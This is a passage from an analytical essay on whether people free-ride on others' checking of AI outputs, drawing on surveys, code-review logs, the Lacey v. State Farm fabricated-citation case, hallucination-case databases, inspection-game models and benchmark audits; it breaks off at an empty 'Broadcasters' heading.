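Most AI users say they check what AI systems tell them, but records from workplaces and courts show many claims and much code that nobody examined closely. That alone doesn't establish free-riding. A user might leave a claim unchecked because she trusts the system, is in a hurry, or expects a colleague to check it. Only the last involves relying on other people. To detect it, researchers need to know whether people check less when others are also checking, or when they believe others are, and field data seldom record this.

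### What users say

For *Alignment Debt* (2025), Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys surveyed 411 AI users, 282 in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria. Of these, 348 (84.6%) said they check AI outputs against other sources. The researchers recruited through social media and through university and professional networks, so the sample doesn't represent either country. About 95% of respondents were under 35, 85% had some higher education, and 79% used AI every day.

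The 84.6% is the share of respondents who named any outside source they use to check answers, however rarely they do so. It doesn't show what share of answers they check. If each of them checked one answer in 50, people would check 1.7% of answers overall, about the same as the 1.6% in the mixed equilibrium for 100 users. If they checked every second answer, the figure would be 42%. The survey also sets a low bar for a check, since the most common source was Google (64.5%) and the typical user who checked consulted only one source.

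Differences between respondents fit the private rule, under which people check when c < pL. Users who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources were more likely to say they check (91.5%, against 80.8% of other users), as expected if they put p higher. Users with slow or weak connections, for whom c is higher, were less likely to say they check (80.7% against 87.2%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

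None of this is evidence of free-riding. Oyemike and colleagues asked how people check, not whether they think that somebody else has.

### Who reviews AI-written code?

Programmers leave better records of their checking than chatbot users do. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a programmer proposes a change by opening a *pull request*, which colleagues can comment on and approve before anyone merges it into the shared code. GitHub logs who reviewed each change but not how carefully they read it, so an approval doesn't prove that anyone checked the code.

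*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses these logs to study open-source projects in AI research and development. It counts a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author gave it a formal review. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, regular contributors increased the amount of code they submitted by a median of 183%, but the review rate for pull requests without traces of AI stayed at roughly 80%. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower.

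That gap disappears when the paper weights the data by contributor, which suggests that it comes from a few people who submit a lot. The review rate is lowest for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once. Their rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use. So part of the difference comes from who these people are and how their projects work, and only the further drop can be due to the agents. The logs don't show whether colleagues stopped reviewing this code because they expected someone else to do it or because there was too much of it.

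People who review AI-written code seem to put at least as much effort into it as into other code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code. It also cites a study by Duma and colleagues that found many AI-generated pull requests receive no review. When they were reviewed, the review often came from another automated system, and the humans involved were often directing the AI agent instead of independently examining its code.

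The most detailed record is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They came close in the tenth month, by which time AI had written about 90% of pull requests, according to the firm's own labels.

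| Share of pull requests with | At first | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so this may not be just a case of people relaxing once another checker arrives, although it looks like one. If the starting shares still held in early 2025, humans commented on 39 of every 100 pull requests at that time and did not review 11. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and humans commented on about 65 and did not review about 99. So people were commenting on more pull requests than before, even as the number that no human reviewed rose ninefold.

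The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. If reviewers had been leaving the work to the AI reviewer, that number should have fallen. Instead, it seems each person had a fixed amount of attention for careful review, and the firm outgrew it. Late in the period, the firm also began to let some pull requests through on AI review and automatic approval, but management made that decision, not individual reviewers.

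Reviewers may still be free-riding in ways these figures don't show. Each reviewer had twice as many pull requests, and people might have commented on more of them without an AI reviewer. The typical reviewer also approved about twice as many pull requests without comment, and some may have read less because the AI had already looked. A firm could test this by switching off its AI reviewer for a random selection of pull requests and seeing whether humans comment on a larger share of them.

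The lighter review did no obvious harm. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that these measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain.

Developers' accounts also point to overload. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) combines interviews with a survey in which only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review. The interviews suggest that developers may turn to AI review because they have too many pull requests. The survey does not support the idea that AI review solves this problem.

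One interviewee described going to the code that an AI comment referred to and reaching their own conclusion. This is a real check, but only of what the AI reviewer pointed out. A developer who works this way never looks at code the AI didn't comment on, which is where any defects it missed would be.

### Lacey v. State Farm

Lawyers may have to explain under oath why they didn't check something. Court papers from *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025), a case in the federal trial court that covers Los Angeles, contain such explanations from three lawyers. Two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Jacquelyn Lacey, who was suing State Farm, her insurer. The two sides disagreed about which documents State Farm could withhold. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge the court had appointed to handle such disputes, asked both sides for a further brief.

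- **April 9, 2025.** A senior lawyer at Ellis George, busy preparing for another trial, emailed an outline to two lawyers at K&L Gates. He had used three AI tools for the research, which he didn't mention, and he had not checked the citations.
- **April 11.** An associate at K&L Gates circulated a draft based on the outline. He had confirmed that the cases he found himself were valid and supported his points. He didn't do this for the cases in the outline, which he believed were "already cite checked".
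- **April 12–13.** A partner at K&L Gates commented on the argument but not the citations. The senior lawyer approved the text, and his firm took over the filing. The partner presumed that this would include a citation check, while the senior lawyer assumed that one had already been done.
- **April 14.** The brief reached Wilner around noon. He looked up several of the cases and found that one didn't seem to exist and that a long quotation from another was not in the decision. He emailed the lawyers at about four o'clock. Two hours later they sent a version that corrected these two items and still contained about half a dozen AI errors.
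- **April 15–18.** Wilner demanded an explanation and a full check. About nine of the 27 citations turned out to be wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

Wilner threw out the brief, refused the request it supported, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He did not penalize individual lawyers. He wrote that the invented authorities had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, and had almost ended up in a judicial order.

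In this case of assumed verification, all three lawyers said they had relied on a check that never took place. The associate thought the cases had been checked before the outline reached him, the senior lawyer thought the people drafting the brief would check them, and the partner thought the check would come at the end. The lawyers were emailing each other throughout, so any of them could have asked whether anyone had looked up the cases.

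The cost of checking doesn't explain the failure. Suppose that looking up a citation takes ten minutes and a lawyer's time is worth $500 an hour. Checking all 27 citations would then cost $2,250, which is worth spending if the chance of a $31,100 penalty is above about 7%. The risk of error was also considerable. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading AI research tools for lawyers produced false information 17% to 33% of the time. The senior lawyer used at least one such tool.

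The associate's conduct is the closest thing in the case to a test of reliance on others. On the same brief and deadline, he checked the cases he knew nobody else had checked and left the ones he thought somebody had. Neither general carelessness nor haste easily explains this difference. But he had found his own cases on Westlaw, a legal database, so they were already open and took less effort to check. All three lawyers also wrote their explanations under threat of sanctions, which gave them a reason to say they thought a colleague had checked rather than admit they hadn't bothered. Wilner said he had no reason to doubt them.

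Wilner's email made matters worse in one respect, because the lawyers treated his incomplete check as a complete one. The partner wrote that he was confident the problem was mostly limited to what Wilner had identified, but Wilner had looked up only some of the cases. The problems he found were a good reason to look up all the others. If he had tried six of the 27 at random and found two faulty, the best estimate would have been seven more faulty cases among the other 21.

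A lawyer in Louisiana made a similar mistake in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). His clerk found invented quotations in a draft written by the chatbot Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented. The lawyer said he had believed the AI's output was accurate. He checked too little, but this was not free-riding, because he was relying on the AI rather than on another person's check.

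### What the count of court decisions can show

Counts of such cases usually come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that the French lawyer Damien Charlotin maintains. Charlotin says it lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI, usually false citations. It also includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The Straits Times describes the database as crowd-sourced.

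On October 10, 2026, the database held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. The total had been 1,455 in mid-May. US entries involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Only 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction.

We can't work out from these figures how often lawyers fail to check. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) notes that many invented citations probably go unnoticed, that courts don't mention many of those they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find. If someone noticed half of the affected filings, courts mentioned half of those in a decision, and half of these decisions reached the database, the 2,184 entries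 would represent about 17,500 filings. If each share were a fifth, they would represent 273,000. To calculate a rate, we would also need to know how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Ochsner, in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, reported five or six new cases a day when the total was 712. Between mid-May and October 10, 2026, the database grew by about five cases a day, though some of these may be older decisions. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reported that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may have started checking more, but the tools may have improved, or judges may have stopped mentioning errors that no longer surprise them.

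In 885 of the database's 1,492 US entries, or 59%, the party was representing itself. Such a person usually has no colleague who might have checked the citations, so the misunderstanding in *Lacey* can't explain most of the known US cases. Most of these people probably trusted the AI or didn't know how to look up a case, though some may have counted on the judge or the other side to catch mistakes.

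The obvious way to test this among lawyers is to compare those who work alone with those who work in teams. If team members check less carefully because they rely on each other, their filings should contain more invented citations than one would expect from the number of people who read them. The database doesn't record firm size, and a list of known errors couldn't answer the question even if it did. A researcher would need to take a random sample of filings and look up every citation.

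### Invented references in research papers

Research papers are easier to audit this way because they are public and have numbered reference lists. An invented reference is also clearer evidence than a copied misprint that nobody read the source, because the source doesn't exist. If an invented reference appears in print, every author, referee and editor who handled the article either didn't look for the source or didn't act on what they found.

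How much we can infer about referees from this depends on how many references they would normally look up. Suppose one of an article's 40 references is invented, and two referees each look up five at random. They will both miss it 77% of the time, even though neither is relying on the other. An audit of published articles also leaves out the invented references that referees caught. To measure what referees contribute, the auditor would have to compare the submitted manuscripts with the published versions.

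False alarms can easily outnumber the invented references that an automated tool finds. The tool might flag every reference that it can't find in a database, including genuine ones with a misspelt title or an obscure publisher. If one reference in 1,000 is invented, and the tool catches all of these but also flags one genuine reference in 100, only about 9% of the flagged references are invented. Auditors therefore have to look for each flagged source by hand before they can report a rate.

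An audit could look for reliance on others by comparing articles with different numbers of authors. Suppose a lone author would spot an invented reference half the time. Three equally careful authors checking independently would miss only one in eight. If the rate of invented references hardly falls as the number of authors rises, authors in teams are probably checking less than they would alone. The auditor would have to compare articles from the same field that have similar numbers of references. The auditor would also need to know how many authors used AI to find references, because a larger team has more people who can add an invented one.

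## What changes when the producer can cut corners?

In the calculations so far, 5% of claims have been false no matter how often people check them. But whoever produces a claim usually decides how much care to take, and may take less if nobody is likely to check. A law firm can skip its citation check, and a developer can release a model with less testing. When producers respond to the chance of being checked, checking can prevent false claims as well as expose them.

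Game theorists study this situation with the *inspection game*, in which one side chooses whether to break a rule and the other chooses whether to spend resources on a check. Von Stengel (2014) mentions applications to arms control, tax audits, fare evasion and pollution. He builds on a game that Melvin Dresher published in 1962, in which an inspector must spread a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) includes a case closer to checking claims, in which one side reports data that it may have manipulated to hide a violation.

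### One producer and one user

The simplest version has one claim, one producer and one user. Suppose careful work always produces a true claim. Cutting corners saves the producer s = $50 but makes the claim false. If the user finds out, the producer loses F = $100, including any fine, refund or lost business. As before, a check costs c = $2 and relying on a false claim costs L = $200. Neither side sees what the other has chosen. The table shows gains and losses relative to the case where the producer takes care and the user doesn't check.

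| | User checks | User doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Producer cuts corners | Producer: s − F = −$50; user: −c = −$2 | Producer: s = $50; user: −L = −$200 |
| Producer takes care | Producer: $0; user: −c = −$2 | Producer: $0; user: $0 |

No cell of the table is stable. If the user always checked, the producer would take care, and the user could then save $2 by not checking. But if she never checked, the producer would cut corners, and she would want to start again. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which the user checks with probability q and the producer cuts corners with probability x:

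- the producer is indifferent when s − qF = 0, so q = s/F = 50%
- the user is indifferent when xL = c, so x = c/L = 1%

This requires F to exceed s and L to exceed c. Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. The user checks just often enough to cancel the producer's saving, and the producer cuts corners just often enough to make a check worth $2.

For this to work, each side's behaviour only has to look random to the other, as Rasmusen (1992) points out in *Comment on Tullock, Hechter, and Wildavsky*. His example is a football captain who chooses plays by whether the time left is an odd or even number. Producers may also differ slightly in how much they save by cutting corners. The 1% who save the most might then always cut corners and the rest never, but a user who can't tell them apart would still face a 1% risk.

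### Why a higher penalty may change nothing

Suppose the penalty doubles to $200. If the user still checks half the time, cutting corners now loses the producer $50 on average, so the producer stops. The user then finds nothing wrong when she checks, so she checks less often. Once she checks less than 25% of the time, cutting corners is profitable again. In the new equilibrium, q is 25% and x is still 1%.

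Tsebelis (1989) made this result well known in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, using the example of speeding drivers and the police. Police officers respond to what drivers do. If the chance of being caught were instead fixed, like the chance of rain, higher fines would make drivers slow down. Tsebelis called overlooking the police's response the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", after the castaway who thought he was alone on his island.

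The same reasoning applies to rewards for good behaviour. If taking care cost the producer only $25 extra, the user would check 25% of the time and x would again stay at 1%. Tsebelis concluded that reducing violations requires changing the inspector's payoffs. Halving the cost of a check to $1, for example, would halve x to 0.5%.

The user gains nothing from the higher penalty. The share of claims that are both false and unchecked rises from 0.5% to 0.75%, and the extra damage equals what she saves by checking less, so her expected cost stays at $2 per claim.

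Tsebelis cited as indirect support a 1978 review by Daniel Nagin, who found too little evidence to confirm that punishment deters crime. This support is weak, because studies too poor to detect a deterrent effect would have led to the same conclusion.

### What happens in the laboratory

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested the prediction on 196 subjects in Leipzig. Subjects first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from each other in each of 30 rounds, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each potential thief had an inspector, who could pay 5 points to look and received 10 for catching a theft. A caught thief lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half, and the order varied between groups.

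The observed figures below cover the middle half of the round-by-round averages in both orders.

| | Punishment of 6 | Punishment of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, theory | 50% | 50% |
| Theft, observed | 54–72% | 33–52% |
| Inspection, theory | 83% | 20% |
| Inspection, observed | 48–64% | 31–56% |

Inspectors checked less when the punishment rose, as Tsebelis would expect, but the drop was much smaller than the theory predicts. Thieves also stole less, which the theory rules out. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009), which appears to draw on the same 196 subjects, also reports that people learned only slowly in this game.

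Subjects responded only partly to the incentives. When the punishment was low, stealing was profitable unless inspectors looked more than 83% of the time. Inspectors rarely looked that often, yet subjects passed up many chances to steal. When the punishment was high, stealing lost money if inspectors looked more than 20% of the time, yet subjects still stole in a third to a half of cases.

Rauhut and Junker tried to reproduce this with simulated players who respond to how often their opponents have stolen or inspected. When the players made no mistakes, theft and inspection averaged the theoretical rates. When random noise made up about half of each decision, the rates resembled the observed ones. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are not fully rational. The fit is less impressive because they could choose the amount of noise, and they acknowledge that its form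 also drives the results. But the experiment itself is good evidence that penalties can reduce violations even when inspectors check less.

Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, also found that fines deterred violations. They start from a different prediction, that fines deter violations while bonuses for compliance encourage violations, which follows from the theory if the inspector collects the fine and pays the bonus. In the example, a user who received the $100 penalty would gain $300 from catching a false claim, and x would fall from 1% to 0.67%. If she instead had to pay the producer a $10 bonus whenever she found careful work, checking would cost her more, and x would rise to 5.7%. The finding that these fines worked therefore agrees with the theory, but is little evidence about fines that go to someone else.

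### The critics' objections

In Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), William Bianco objects that the two sides usually meet more than once, so they could agree that the producer takes care and the user doesn't check. As Rauhut and Junker explain the objection, higher punishments would then reduce violations, because the two sides would need fewer repeated meetings to sustain such a deal. Rauhut and Junker side with Tsebelis, who thought such deals were unrealistic, and find them plausible only in small towns with few police officers. A company that buys from the same AI supplier every day is more like the small town. But with the payoffs above, the producer expects to earn $0 whether or not it keeps the deal, so the user would have to offer it something extra, such as a higher price.

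Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, argue that even when both sides move at once, the penalty result holds only if they choose between separate options, such as speeding or not, and the change in payoffs is small enough. Raising the penalty from $40 to $60, for example, is too large a change. At $40 the producer always cuts corners because the saving is larger than the penalty, while at $60 it does so 1% of the time. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also show that the result fails if the policy-maker moves first.

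The other critic in the 1990 exchange, Peter Ordeshook, argued that a model of crime needs more than two players. Adding players matters when users share a claim, because they can leave the checking to each other.

### Many users who rely on each other's checks

The following derivation combines the inspection game with the volunteer's dilemma and does not come from a published paper. Suppose n identical users decide independently whether to check, and a single check exposes a false claim to everyone and triggers the penalty F. The producer now cares about the detection rate, the chance that at least one user checks:

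- the producer is indifferent when 1 − (1 − q)^n = s/F
- each user is indifferent when xL(1 − q)^(n − 1) = c
- therefore x = c / (L(1 − s/F)^((n − 1)/n))

For large n, this is close to c/(L(1 − s/F)), or 1%/0.5 = 2%.

| Users | Chance that a given user checks | Detection rate | Rate of corner-cutting | Claims that are false and unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 29% | 50% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
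| 10 | 6.7% | 50% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 50% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The detection rate doesn't change, because it depends only on what the producer stands to gain and lose. Free-riding instead raises the rate of corner-cutting. In a large group, a user who skips her check still has a 50% chance that someone else makes one, so the claim has to be twice as risky before checking is worth $2 to her.

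The penalty result now weakens. If F rises to $200, the detection rate needed to deter the producer falls to 25%. Each user can then count on others to catch corner-cutting only 25% of the time, so she starts checking at a lower risk, and corner-cutting falls from 2% to about 1.3%.

The higher penalty gives users slightly more true claims to use, but about 1% of claims are still false and unchecked, as they were at the lower penalty. In a large group this share is always close to c/L, the same limit that applied when the error rate was fixed.

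The model assumes that everyone knows the payoffs, that checks never fail, and that their results reach all users in time. It also fixes F at $100 regardless of the number of users. If every user who heard about an error switched to another producer, F would grow with the number of users, and corner-cutting would fall back towards 1%. The share of claims that are false and unchecked would stay at about 1%.

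Another assumption is that careful work never produces a false claim. Suppose instead that 5% of careful claims are false, as in the running example, and that the producer pays the penalty for honest mistakes too. A large group would then expose about 80% of false claims even if the producer never cut corners. At that detection rate, cutting corners would pay only if it saved more than about $76. With s = $50, the producer would take care every time, because users checking for honest mistakes would also catch false claims that came from cutting corners.

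Wrong beliefs do more damage here than when the error rate was fixed. Suppose 50 of the 100 users assume that someone has already checked, while the other 50 keep checking at the equilibrium rate of 0.7%. The chance of detection falls from 50% to 29%, and cutting corners now earns the producer about $21 on average. A producer who knew this would cut corners every time until users noticed. If about a fifth of users checked instead, as in the largest volunteering experiments, detection would be nearly certain and cutting corners would never pay.

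### Announcing the rate in advance

The user could do better by committing to a checking rate before the producer decides. If she announces that she will check 51% of the time, and the producer believes her, cutting corners would lose the producer $1 on average. The producer therefore takes care, and she spends $1.02 per claim instead of losing $2. In a group of 100, if one member could commit to the same rate, she would protect everyone for $1.02, compared with the group's expected cost of $200 in the equilibrium without commitment.

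Higher penalties then help as well. With F at $200, checking 26% of the time is enough, which costs 52 cents.

Researchers call this *inspector leadership*. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, find that it leads to legal behaviour under reasonable assumptions, and apply it to inspections that can raise false alarms. In the example, if 5% of checks wrongly condemned careful work, the user would have to check about 53% of the time. In the published version of von Stengel's paper, *Recursive inspection games* (2016), the inspector commits to the same random schedule as in the game without commitment, but the other side obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain, instead of sometimes breaking them.

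Commitment is hard because a checking rate that works also looks like a waste of money. The producer takes care, so every check confirms the claim, and the user is tempted to save a dollar by quietly stopping. Tsebelis relied on this temptation when he argued that his result holds even if the police move first. If they patrolled more than the equilibrium rate, drivers would stop speeding, and the police would then want to patrol less. This is a fair objection to an announcement that nobody enforces, but it doesn't apply to an inspector who can't go back on the plan, for instance because a law requires the audits.

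The announced inspection rate should also be higher than the minimum that makes cheating unprofitable, because the Leipzig subjects often stole even when stealing lost them money. But they had to learn the rate from experience, and a company that knows it may calculate more carefully.

For the lawyers in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a citation check was worth its cost if the chance of the penalty was above about 7%. If half of all unchecked briefs contained an invented citation, a court could raise the chance above that level by committing to check the citations in one brief in six and to impose the same penalty whenever it found an invented one.

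### What AI developers spend on accuracy

*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models companies that buy answers from language models and resell them. Each seller publicly chooses a model and a price, and privately decides how much effort to put into verifying the answers. A customer who receives a false answer notices it and leaves for good. Sellers verify only to keep customers' future business, so those who place no value on it don't verify at all and compete only on price and choice of model.

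Customers have to pay more than cost, because a seller who earns no profit from a customer doesn't mind losing her. Competition would otherwise push the price down to cost. In the paper's example, with the numbers read as dollars, an answer from the cheaper model costs the seller 5 cents and is wrong 20% of the time. Spending 12.5 cents on verification lowers the error rate to about 10%. The price has to be about 36 cents, including a profit of 19 cents, for customers to believe the seller's promise to verify.

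Sellers verify more when more of their customers have a lot to lose, as in law or medicine. In the example, sellers use the cheaper model until about a quarter of customers are of this kind, and then switch to a more accurate one. (Iyidogan and Ozkes report that the error rate falls below 2% at the highest effort, but their formula gives about 5% for the cheaper model and 3% for the better one.)

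Free-riding can't arise in the model because customers notice every error at no cost. Suppose they notice only one error in ten, although unnoticed errors do just as much harm. The seller risks much less by skipping verification, so the profit needed to keep it honest rises from 19 to about 78 cents. The price would be 95 cents, but an answer is worth only 75 cents to customers with low stakes. They would stop buying, even though most of them would be willing to pay for the verification itself.

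AI developers choose how much to spend on accuracy, but not which answers will be false, so the inspection game fits them badly in one respect. A variant of the many-user model can allow for the remaining errors occurring by chance. Suppose an error rate of p costs the developer $0.20/p per claim, so that halving the error rate doubles the cost. The developer weighs this cost against the penalties it expects, and a large group of users checks as before.

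| Penalty per exposed error | Spending per claim | Error rate | Detection rate | Claims that are false and unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1.37 | 15% | 93% | 1% |
| $100 | $4.00 | 5% | 80% | 1% |
| $200 | $5.40 | 3.7% | 73% | 1% |

Higher penalties reduce errors steadily in this version, because the developer can always spend a little more. Users respond by checking less, so the share of claims that are false and unchecked again stays at c/L. The cost function is only an illustration, and other functions would give different error rates.

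Penalties may also be small or absent. In the court decisions described earlier, the courts sanctioned the lawyers and litigants who filed invented citations, not the companies whose tools produced them. A developer may lose a customer over a bad answer, but only if the customer notices the error and has a better alternative. If F is below s in the original game, the producer cuts corners every time, however often users check. Users would then be right to check everything or to stop using the product.

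Finally, a developer's decision about how much to spend on accuracy affects millions of answers, so its average accuracy is harder to hide than the quality of a single claim. Customers who share their experiences, or read a reliable benchmark, can choose a more accurate product without checking any particular answer. That would give the developer a reason to spend on accuracy even if nobody punished it for individual errors, although somebody would still have to pay for the tests.

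## Who checks anyway because they have enough at stake?

Someone may pay for a test alone because the answer is worth at least as much to her as the test costs. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson called a group *privileged* if at least one member gains enough from a shared good to provide it alone. Such a group doesn't have to agree on whose turn it is to pay or collect money from anyone.

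### One large stake among many small ones

Suppose a thorough check of a claim costs $300, and the claim has the usual 5% chance of being false. If it is false, 99 users lose $200 each and one loses $10,000. A check is then worth $10 on average to each of the 99 and $500 to the last user. She checks the claim, comes out $200 ahead on average, and publishes the result, which saves the others an average total of $990. She has no reason to wait for them to check, because she knows none of them would spend $300 to save $10.

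This depends on how the stakes are spread. In the table below they always add up to $1,490.

| Value of a check to each user | Who checks | Chance of a check | Average net gain to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 for one, $10 for 99 | The user with $500 at stake | 100% | $1,190 |
| $500 for two, $5 for 98 | Each of the two, 40% of the time | 64% | $714 |
| $14.90 for all 100 | Nobody | 0% | $0 |

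With two large users, the waiting problem returns, because each would check only if the other didn't. In this volunteer's dilemma, each skips the check with probability c/(pL) = 300/500 = 0.6, so neither checks 36% of the time. A second interested party can therefore make a check less likely. But two people with $500 each at stake may well find each other and split the cost, which 100 people with $14.90 each probably won't do.

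Olson concluded that small members of a group tend to exploit large ones. In the first row, the large user does all the checking and receives about a third of the benefit. "Exploit" is a strong word, since she would check even if the other 99 users didn't exist.

A privileged group can still do too little checking. The large user will pay up to $500 for a check, although the group gains $1,490 from it. If the check cost $600, nobody would make it, and the group would miss a net gain of $890. When she does check, she gains the same $200 whether or not she publishes what she finds.

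### What if money moves from one payer to another?

People can also differ in how much money they have. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian studied this in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986), for goods where contributions add up, such as checking a long document or a large body of code. They found that moving money between contributors leaves the total contribution unchanged, as long as nobody loses more than they were contributing. Larger transfers can raise the total.

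Suppose two firms depend on the same software library and each has $60,000. Each firm keeps paying for checks until their combined spending on checks equals what it has left for its own projects.

| Budgets | Spending on checks | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 and $60,000 | $20,000 and $20,000 | $40,000 |
| $50,000 and $70,000 | $10,000 and $30,000 | $40,000 |
| $30,000 and $90,000 | $0 and $45,000 | $45,000 |
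| $0 and $120,000 | $0 and $60,000 | $60,000 |

In the second row, the richer firm increases its spending on checks by exactly as much as the poorer firm cuts. In the third row, the poorer firm has already stopped contributing and can't cut back further, so total checking rises when the richer firm spends part of its extra money on checks. Making budgets more equal can therefore reduce checking, just as spreading the stakes evenly did for the $300 check.

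### The large shareholder

Shareholders face a similar free-rider problem in monitoring managers. A shareholder who discovers that management is wasting money can raise the value of everyone's shares, but she pays for the investigation herself. In *Large Shareholders and Corporate Control*, Shleifer and Vishny (1986) modeled a company whose many small owners may each find monitoring not worthwhile, and argued that a large minority shareholder partly solves the problem.

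Suppose an investigation costs $5 million and would raise the value of a company by $20 million. A shareholder with 1% of the company would gain $200,000, so she wouldn't pay for the investigation herself. Only a shareholder with more than 25% would.

In the model in *The Effect of a Large Shareholder on Corporate Value*, the largest shareholder buys more precise information about the manager's effort when her stake is larger. But a larger stake also exposes her to more of the company's own risk, so an investor who only wanted to avoid losses would usually do better to spread her money and let someone else do the monitoring.

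In *Blockholders*, a survey of the theory and evidence, Edmans and Holderness (2018) describe large shareholders as critical in addressing free-rider problems. It is less clear that these shareholders help by monitoring. Zeckhauser and Pound (1990) cite studies in which share prices rose significantly when a new large shareholder arrived. But the biggest gains came when the new shareholder seemed to be trying to take control of the company, so the other owners benefited from a possible takeover rather than from long-term monitoring.

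### Benchmarks

The parties with large stakes in an AI benchmark are the organisation that made it and the developers who compete on it. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects, and automated tests check whether a model has solved each one. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each candidate problem, and developers soon began reporting their scores on it when they released new models.

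OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported serious flaws in the set after it had been in wide use for 18 months. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these problems, or about 82, had flawed tests or descriptions. In one, the tests required a function whose name the problem never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

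Those 82 problems are about 16% of the full set. If models could solve them only after seeing the answers, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. That limit hardly matters for a model that solves a third of the problems, but checking the problems became more valuable as scores approached it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were holding it back.

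OpenAI had made the set and competed with other developers on the scores. It also tracks coding ability as part of its safety framework. The problems were public, so anyone else could have paid for the same review, but few people who read a benchmark score have enough at stake to hire six engineers per problem.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, had a similar reason to recheck FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch completed the original 300 problems in February 2025 and another 50 (Tier 4) in June 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch released a new version on June 12 that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to *FrontierMath Tiers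 1-3 (v2)*. By then the main set had been complete for over 15 months and Tier 4 for almost a year.

Epoch keeps all but 12 of the current problems private, so free-riding doesn't explain why outsiders failed to find these errors. OpenAI was better placed to find them. It commissioned and owns the 300 original questions, and can see the problems and solutions except for a holdout set of 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

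### Opposing counsel

In court, the other side can gain from finding a false citation. Suppose that looking up the 27 citations in a brief costs $2,250, as in the earlier estimate for *Lacey v. State Farm*. If exposing an invented case would raise the opponent's chance of winning a $500,000 dispute by five percentage points, finding one is worth $25,000 to the opponent. The search is then worth its cost if the chance of finding an invented case is above 9%.

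In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an early and widely reported case of invented citations, the airline's lawyers told the court they couldn't find most of the cases cited against their client. In *Lacey*, the retired magistrate judge found the first errors, but he did so within hours of receiving the brief, so State Farm's lawyers had little time to find them first.

An opponent has no reason to look up a citation for a point that both sides accept. In some proceedings the court hears only one side, and in others the opponent has no lawyer and may not know how to look up a case. The judge is then the only person likely to check. Even when opposing counsel finds an invented case, they may mention it only in settlement talks. If the dispute then settles, there is no court decision about the citation, so databases of such decisions can't show how often this happens.

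### Broadcasters

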